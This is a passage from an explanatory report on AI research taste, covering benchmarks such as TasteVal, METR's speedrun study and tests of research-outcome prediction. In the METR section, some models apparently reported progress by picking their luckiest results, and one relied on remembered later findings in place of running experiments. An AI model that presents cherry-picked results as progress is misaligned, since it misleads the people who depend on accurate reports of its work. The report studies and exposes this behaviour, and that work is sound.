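Research on grant proposals tests judgement more directly, since reviewers don't carry out the projects they score. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Projects with scores one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations, even when the applicants had similar records. This suggests that expert reviewers can tell better proposals from worse ones to some extent, though the study didn't include unfunded proposals.

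However, reviewers who know a field well may judge its proposals too harshly. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned proposals to reviewers at a leading research university, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to very novel ones. Specialists may have been too harsh or may have noticed real flaws that outsiders missed, and the scores alone can't settle which. But the low scores for novelty are a reason to be cautious about using established taste to judge work at the frontier.

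Other evidence suggests that some skills do transfer. Christian Schunn and John Anderson (1999) asked memory specialists and experienced researchers from other areas of psychology to design experiments about a problem in human memory. The specialists knew more about the subject, but both groups shared general skills of designing and interpreting experiments that most undergraduates lacked. The study was small, and the outsiders had moved only from one area of psychology to another.

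Sourbut reaches a similar conclusion without citing a study. He thinks general principles of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, transfer fairly well, while a sense of what counts as new or interesting in a field comes only from working in it. Somebody who learns new fields unusually quickly may then seem to have general taste, when she actually has a talent for acquiring it, which is a high value of *a* in the stock equation.

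It is also unclear how far taste transfers between tasks in AI systems. *Taste* tests how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. One of its developers doubts that training a model on one such test would easily improve its results on others where good answers are equally hard to verify.

### How much researchers differ

If some people have much better taste than others, a system that matched the best of them could save a large share of experiments. Forecasters at AI Futures set the median researcher's taste at 1 and assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. In their model, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, so that researcher could get from 27 experiments what the median researcher gets from 100. They also assume that taste rises by the same factor for each standard deviation, which works out to about 1.5. A researcher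 at the 90th percentile would then have a taste of about 1.7, and one at the 99th about 2.7.

These assumptions draw on a survey of only twelve people, who gave their opinions on something nobody has measured. Their answers implied about the same increase per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, which supports a constant factor. To interpret the answers, the forecasters had to assume the size of the group in which the "top" researcher ranked first. AI Futures acknowledge that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

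The same forecasters had earlier published a similar figure for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which they put the gap in taste between an AI company's median and best researchers at about 3. That forecast also relied partly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later warned that it depended substantially on intuitive judgement. The two figures therefore do little to confirm each other.

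Large differences in pay don't necessarily mean large differences in researchers' quality, even though companies risk their own money on pay. The most sought-after AI researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and hundreds of times as much as a postdoc. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains that a small difference in quality can lead to a very large difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several lesser people can't replace her. An improvement to a popular AI model reaches nearly a billion users at once. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run, so hiring more researchers can't make up for choosing experiments poorly.

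Epoch AI illustrate this with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps if they all find the same two. Without the star, the company would need 15 experiments to get three insights. If each experiment cost $10 million (a hypothetical figure of ours), the extra five would cost $50 million, so it would be worth paying the star $30 million even though her taste is only 1.5 times as good.

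High pay may also reflect things other than taste. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and many of them manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race may pay a great deal for a slight advantage. The gap in taste may still be large, but we can't infer its size from pay. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers. Existing tests use small, isolated tasks, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a lot of coordination.

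## Whether more capable AI needs fewer experiments

The research taste of humans is hard to compare because they seldom work on the same problem with the same equipment. AI systems are easier to compare, since anyone with enough money can give twenty of them the same task and budget and repeat the test several times. Several groups tried this in 2026, but they measured different resources. TasteVal measures time on a single chip, studies of program search count the programs tested, and a study of a training contest adds up the dollars spent.

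### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published an unused task as an example. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. A sensible first experiment is to give every language an equal share and filter nothing, as a baseline for judging later filters.

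The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so the tested model gets no credit for programming skill. Other AI systems check the descriptions and reports to stop the researcher from leaving decisions to the coding agent and the coding agent from giving advice.

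The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Each task had three experts on average, so this baseline is stronger than a typical expert's result. Each of the 20 models made six attempts at each task, and its result is the average of those attempts.

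Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. A model that matches the expert's final score after 20 of the 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 40/20 = 2, however much it improves afterwards. If the expert instead passes the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Weak models may never match even an expert's first attempt, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 and convert the result.

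This method can exaggerate a small lead because it counts all 40 hours for the weaker run, even if that run's score stopped improving earlier. Suppose an expert reaches her final score at hour 25. A model that also reaches that score at hour 25, and then improves slightly, gets a multiplier of 1.6 although it was no faster. The method also exaggerates a model's shortfall when the expert is ahead.

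### Faster progress to similar scores

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
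| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |

With the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 beat the experts by more than the margin of error. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its multiplier. The margins of error are wide because a model's multiplier often differs enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

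Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, for example, the multiplier rose by a factor of 2.7 and the final score by only 13%.

The two measures can diverge because most of the progress in a run comes early. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of her reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but its score after 40 hours is 1.1, only 10% higher than hers. If curves flatten further as scores rise, each small gain in score saves more chip time than the last, which may account for part of the acceleration. A company that needs a particular improvement gets the full time saving, but one that wants the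 best result from a fixed budget gains much less.

The last column of the table doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 needs half as many experiments as an expert, because an experiment in TasteVal has no fixed size. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while the model Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment. Everyone was also told to use the whole budget, so the number of experiments depended more on how long each one was than on how many were needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 write its own code, it did about three times as many training runs and got nearly the same multiplier, 0.80 instead of 0.84. TasteVal therefore shows that better models need less chip time for a given result, which should also save calendar time because the experiments run one after another. It remains unclear whether the models need fewer experiments.

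### What more thinking buys

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much a single model thought. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest setting. They then tried a version that had to produce 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.3.

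On six of the tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the estimate is right, the model saved 11 of the 40 chip hours, worth about $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Their cost figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140. The extra thinking would pay for itself if each experiment used more than about five chips instead of one, assuming the same percentage saving. It could also be worth the money to someone in a hurry, because the model did it while experiments were running.

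The models still cost far less than people. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think the models could do considerably better if their runs cost as much as the experts' did.

### Noise, missing scores and new ideas

The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured early on how much the score varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which would also have shown how much the score varied by chance. Checking for luck matters more as the number of experiments grows. If a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, the best of them will on average look 1.87 standard deviations better than it is.

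The models also depended on having a clear score. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, and their performance might have dropped just as much, so the lower multipliers do not show that the models fell behind them.

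When the score was missing, both models made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of its training data for testing, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Designing a good substitute for the outcome that matters is part of experimental taste, and drug researchers face the same problem when they choose a laboratory model of a disease.

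To see where the gains came from, Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI system classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed a component's structure. None included a component new to the literature, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. The human submissions were no more original. Of these, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% changed a component's structure. Forty chip hours may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not need it. Either way, the experts' results provide no evidence that a more inventive researcher would have scored higher.

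TasteVal leaves out much of real research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that take one chip and can usually be scored in under ten minutes, while leading companies run much larger experiments and run many at once. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. If models are improving more slowly at that, research taste overall is improving more slowly than the trend suggests. But the developers did little to optimise the setup, and AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically for experimental taste, so performance could also rise faster.

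### Counting tests in program search

Experiments are easier to count in program search, where a language model writes variations on a computer program and another program scores each one. The best variations then go back to the model as examples for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this method to find new mathematical constructions. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch took 2 million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing to solve one instance of a problem.

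Later systems reportedly needed far fewer experiments. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which needed thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that took fewer than 150 programs to beat AlphaEvolve's result on fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *The Little Scientist* reports a top-ranked result after 2,100 calls to a language model.

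The systems worked on different problems and differ in much besides the model, so these numbers don't show that smarter models have cut the need for experiments ten-thousandfold. FunSearch used small models to change a single short function, and its developers found no benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files and gives the model much more information about earlier attempts. It also uses both the fast Gemini Flash, which supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro, which supplies better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

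A single program can also contain a large search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve can write search strategies, which a computer then runs cheaply. A program counts as one test even if it tries a million arrangements of circles. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records for $28, but its starting program already improves many arrangements. Much of the exploration has moved from the language model to ordinary software, which makes each trial cheaper but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trials.

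A fair test would change only the model or only the search method. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares two search methods using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On five mathematical problems, the new method got better scores with 153 to 243 model calls on average, while the older one made 800. Both methods tested the same number of programs, so the new one reduced model calls but not experiments.

The same study also tested the newer Gemini 3 Flash on two of these problems. With every search method, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on one problem and worse on the other. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) ran FunSearch's procedure with models from the Llama, Phi and Granite families and also got different scores for each. The choice of model therefore affects the results, but neither comparison measures how many tests a more capable model saves.

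### The price of a faster training run

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared models on the NanoGPT speedrun (METR, 2026). This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. To estimate how fast humans make progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI system also estimated the work behind each record from the record's code. Both methods suggest that each 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours, or about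 $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and the use of 32 chips, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their programs, because the models had been picking their luckiest results. The other four models made real gains, with expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, and its horizon corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%.

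Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, so the better agents did not get their results by reasoning alone. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its program, most of which just changed the values of the same few quantities. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or about $170 each, while Opus 4.8 probably spent more than $2,000 on experiments for a gain that METR considers equal to one or two human contributions. METR attributes some of this to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to far more chips than people usually use. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

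The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the two best agents' ideas. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by studying where the run spent its time, but he called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". Some changes worked only because they were fitted to the contest's exact target.

The dollar figures are rough because they depend on an estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. With the estimate of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 is $3,300. It falls to $120 if the improvement costs $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The finding that the newer models made real progress and the older ones did not is more secure, because it does not depend on this estimate.

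METR also found that memory can easily be mistaken for research skill. In trial runs that started from a 2024 version of the program, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply improvements it remembered, which people had found after that version. It could skip the experiments because others had already done them. METR therefore moved the starting point to 2026 and checked that none of the models could recall the later records.

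### Why running an agent twice does not double the result

If an agent can outperform a person for $1,000, it might seem that running it ten times would outperform $10,000 of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them eventually, but an agent can only reach those below a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

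λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. With spending measured in thousands of dollars, let r_A = 0.5 and r_H = 0.05.

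| Money spent | Share found by the agent alone | Share found by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 37% | 22% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $10,000. Spending another $10,000 on it adds almost nothing, while spending the same amount on a person would find a further 24% of the apples. The best plan is to spend about $3,600 on the agent and the rest on people. With $20,000 in total, this plan finds 71% of the apples, more than either would find alone.

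In this model, an agent can become more capable by finding the improvements within its reach faster or by extending its reach. If r_A doubles, the agent gets the same results for half the money but still stops at 40%. If λ rises to 0.6, it can find improvements that it couldn't have found before, however much it spent. The recent TasteVal results look more like the first kind of progress, because chip time fell much faster than final scores rose, although a curve that flattens but has no fixed limit could produce the same pattern.

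Even easy improvements can take a lot of trial and error, as an example cited by Cunningham and Shetty shows. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. In about two days, it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself but did not consider them groundbreaking. A person would have found 700 trials tedious, but the agent could run them with little time and computing power because each training run took about five minutes on one chip.

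The model assumes that finding one apple does not help anyone find the next, whereas a good experiment often makes the next discovery easier. It also treats progress purely as search and leaves out any shortage of chips. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge both simplifications. They estimate that an agent in March 2026 could replace between a week and a month of professional work before its progress stalled.

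### Too few experiments in open-ended research

A model can also run fewer experiments because it stops too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning, and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then reviewed its work.

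They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and its initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But it tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. In the project on personas, it had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other, it rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for.

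A small test can easily miss a real effect. In the earlier medical trial example, researchers needed 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 16 per group, they would miss it about 70% of the time. A researcher who drops each idea after one failed test of this size will run few experiments, but she will discard most of her good ideas.

The agent could have run better tests, as it used less than half of its reasoning budget on either project. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out the main weaknesses, and the agent responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. It found a realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too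 small and it contributed nothing new.

The same model, Opus 4.8, matched the best experts' final scores in TasteVal and had the longest expenditure horizon in METR's study. In both, a numerical score showed whether each experiment had helped. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer and how much evidence was enough. TasteVal scores also fell when the scoring rule was hidden, though this is weak evidence by itself. Together, these results suggest that the saving in chip time applies mainly to problems with a clear measure of success.

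Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who knew they were reading an AI system's work, may have preferred their own approach. The original authors also had months to work and much more computing time. Some of the study's organisers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The organisers published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as Opus 4.8 to reach the same score, but nobody has yet shown that Opus 5.5 is better at deciding when an idea deserves a larger experiment.

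## How well AI predicts which research ideas will work

A researcher can skip an experiment if she can predict its result well enough to act on it. A good predictor therefore mainly reduces the number of experiments, which also saves calendar time when each experiment is slow. Several groups have tested whether AI systems can make such predictions about research ideas.

Some tests check whether an AI can tell which ideas worked better, using measured results. Other tests check whether its predictions agree with people, such as experts who rate proposals or scientists who later cite a paper. Agreement is easier to test because nobody has to carry out the ideas.

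The two kinds of test can give different results, partly because experts can be wrong about what will work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier comparison where experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the model's ideas lost this advantage when researchers carried them out. Experts also care about more than the measured result. Training a slightly larger model on the same data will usually improve its score, but few experts would call that a promising idea.

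### An early test in neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known early test. Luo and colleagues took 200 abstracts of recent neuroscience papers, rewrote each one to report a substantially different result, and tested whether language models and neuroscientists could pick the original. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Each model's answer was the version to which it assigned a higher probability, so the models did not have to explain their choices.

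The study found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods. But scientists write abstracts after they know the result, so their descriptions of the background may contain hints that a researcher deciding whether to run an experiment would not have.

BrainBench also showed that models and people find different questions hard. The correlation between how difficult questions were for a model and for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Adding a human opinion to a model's prediction may therefore help more than adding a second model.

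### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider BrainBench easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores more than 80%. They built a harder test from AI conference papers. Each question describes two competing methods from the same paper, such as two ways to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, and leaves out the results. The predictor must pick the method that did better on more benchmarks.

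Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked each question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, random guessing scores 50% on average if the same guess is kept for both orders, and 25% if a new guess is made for each.

GPT-4.1, with a tool for finding earlier papers, got about 52% right. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77% right on 1,585 new pairs, each of which included at least one method published after the model's original training data ended. When they instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it got only 48% right. Predicting which idea will work therefore seems closer to the recognition that Kahneman and Klein describe than to deliberate planning, although the model may simply have written poor reasoning.

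The comparison with people is less precise. Twenty-five experts judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so luck may explain part of it. The human figure rises to 60% if we count only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on shortcuts. They had an AI system suggest hundreds of simple rules that the model might be following, such as preferring the more mathematical method. Across the 289 rules they kept, the model's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the rule gave the right answer and 68.5% when it gave the wrong one. The model therefore relies on such patterns to some extent, but it can often choose correctly when they are misleading.

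The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, about half of them from an AI system. Given 33 pairs of a new idea and an existing method, the trained model correctly predicted which would work better 21 times, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Always picking the existing method might also beat random guessing, because many new ideas fail. But even a weak prediction can be useful, because testing an idea takes much longer than making a prediction. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas, whereas the experts in the other comparison took about nine minutes per prediction.

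Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a much smaller model can learn this skill. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks and used most of them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. It picked the better method in 77.1% of the remaining pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. The small model was right 71% of the time when the two methods' scores were about one standard deviation apart and about 85% of the time when they were two or three apart, so it was less likely to be wrong when choosing the worse method would lose more performance.

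These results depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. The test methods came from the same years as the training methods, and the model may have read some of the papers before Mule and colleagues trained it. The model's best version got 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' questions, about ten points less than Wen and colleagues' own system. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version reached 50%, and neither did GPT-5. Some of these failures occurred because the models' answers changed with the order of the methods, but a laboratory working in a new area could not rely on the model to get 77% right.

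### Predicting the next experiment

Predicting the next experiment's result from earlier ones is closer to daily research than comparing finished methods is. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs. They gave a model the task, the earlier experiments with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and asked it to predict the next score.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. On this scale, predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would make errors, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. By repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each, they estimated that this noise sets a minimum error of 0.211. The real minimum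 is probably higher, because they did not count differences in how the coding agent might carry out the same description.

The best models have an error of about 0.41, roughly halfway between the 0.608 error from repeating the last score and the 0.211 error of a perfect predictor. If scores in a run usually change by 10 points from one experiment to the next, a model would miss the next score by about 4 points, compared with 6 for repeating the last score and 2 for a perfect predictor. That is accurate enough to identify an experiment that will fail badly, but not to determine which of two similar variations is better.

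Prediction has also improved slowly. The average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Better score prediction is therefore probably not the main reason TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently accelerated. Models may have become better at proposing experiments, or small improvements in prediction may save a lot of chip time.

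In TasteVal, as in most research, nobody runs the experiments that were rejected. Kanke gave six models seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, so recent that few follow-up studies existed. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments. It set a threshold for a result to pass, stated the probability of a pass, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Unlike in TasteVal, a separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked.

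Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gives every experiment the average pass rate. Part of this advantage requires no insight into particular experiments, because some models set stricter thresholds than others. Their pass rates ranged from 20% to 55%, and a forecaster who knew only each model's rate would score about 0.22. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five proposals, forecast the outcomes about equally well, so designing the experiments did not measurably help.

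The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. Three AI auditors judged which of the five experiments was most valuable, and the model had ranked that one first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the experiment the model had written down first was the most valuable about as often. The models also tended to favour experiments that were likely to pass, which were not necessarily the ones most worth running. When a sound experiment missed its threshold, the reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis.

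AI models made all these judgements of value, and no human researchers took the test. The experiments were also cheap, at about $15 for a set of five, including the model's work in proposing them, so skipping one would save about $3 at most. Prediction matters more when an idea takes 103 hours to try.

### Agreement with people

Experts often disagree about research proposals, which limits what a test of agreement can measure. To build *Taste*, ten AI safety researchers rated proposals written by an AI system. At first, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair one researcher had rated the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers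 agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time.

The AI models agreed with the researchers between about 41% and 60% of the time. Only the best model, Fable 5, did better than chance by more than the margin of error, and it improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals switched places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. The models do not yet share the researchers' preferences, but we can't tell from these scores who is better at predicting which proposals would succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals.

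*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) also found that leading models judged research with close to chance accuracy when given only written criteria. It proposes training them on records of what each field has published and in which journals. These records would provide far more examples than ten researchers can produce, but the models would also learn the journals' mistakes.

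Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Their best model chose correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 did almost as well without this training, at 81.6%. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training examples, and training still helped when both papers had a link to the same professor.

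This kind of taste also partly carried over to other fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved from 64% to 71% on physics, while the version trained on all fields reached 81%.

Predicting citations does not directly save experiments, because an abstract usually reports results the researchers already have. Tong and colleagues therefore used one of their trained judges to teach another model to propose ideas. Three other AI models rated its proposals above those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody has tested any of these ideas by experiment, so the model may have mainly learned to write proposals that other models rate highly.

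*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely AI research proposals matched the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026, both in the earlier work they cited and in their ideas. Six models with access to papers in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 produced more than 90,000 proposals. Human papers match each other only loosely. In machine learning systems, for example, they score 20.8% on citations and 13.6% on ideas. Averaged over the four areas, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human papers' scores on citations and 18% on ideas.

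The models often chose the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Some of this gap may reflect a lack of experimental results instead of poor taste, because the researchers had usually tried several approaches before publishing the one that worked, whereas the models had to write their proposals without running any experiments. Leaked answers do not seem to have affected the result much, since the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones, whose training data might have included the 2026 papers.

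This test also counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a miss. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts judged the AI proposals weakest on expected chance of success, especially those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is some evidence that the unmatched proposals were not overlooked opportunities, but it rests on expert opinion, and the experts Wen and colleagues recruited could not predict success better than chance.

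### How many experiments the predictions save

Suppose a researcher has two ideas and can try only one. If she picks at random, she gets the better idea half the time. Using a predictor that is correct for 77% of pairs raises that to 77%. Trying both would always find the better idea, so the predictor provides more than half the benefit of a second experiment.

The saving can be larger when she has many ideas. If the predictions and the true quality of the ideas both follow bell curves, the share of pairs that the predictor gets right is

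A = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation between prediction and quality. We can use this to estimate the average gain from ranking 100 ideas and trying only the top one. The last column of the table gives the number of ideas she would have to try, without a predictor, for the best of them to be equally good.

| Accuracy on pairs | Source | Correlation | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent number of trials |
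|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Best expert on each topic | 0.31 | 0.8 | 2 to 3 |
| 63.6% | Trained GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | 0.41 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 77% | Trained GPT-4.1, published ideas | 0.75 | 1.9 | 20 |

One trial replaces about twenty if the predictor is as accurate as it was on published ideas, but only about four if its accuracy matches that on unpublished ones. The strict scoring slightly understates both accuracies, because a researcher who gets inconsistent answers can still choose at random. Four is probably the more realistic figure for work at the frontier, though it is based on only 33 pairs.

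The figure for published ideas is too optimistic for several reasons. Complete failures are seldom published, so the model has been trained on few of them. Descriptions taken from a published paper can also hint at the result, for example if the authors explain the winning method more carefully. In some tests, the result may have been in the model's original training data. A new idea has no published result to include in that data, and it may not resemble anything the model was trained on.

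As with any surrogate, picking the top-scoring idea out of 100 tends to select one whose score is too high. The bell-curve formula accounts for random errors but not for a bias that affects a whole group of ideas, such as overrating complicated methods.

A laboratory can check for such a bias by also testing a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random. If it rejects 90 of 100 ideas and tests 10 of those 90, it runs 10 tests it would otherwise have skipped, but it learns how accurate the predictor is on the laboratory's own ideas.

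## Exploration by many researchers or many AI copies

A company that wants results sooner can put more researchers on a problem or run more copies of an AI system. This mainly saves calendar time. It often increases the number of experiments, because researchers or copies working at the same time start experiments before seeing each other's results.

### Rounds and tests

The programmer looking for one faulty change among 1,024 needs ten rounds if she runs one test per round and halves the range each time. With three computers, she can test three evenly spaced versions at once and cut the range to a quarter. In general, k tests per round divide the range into k + 1 parts, so she needs log 1,024 / log (k + 1) rounds.

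| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
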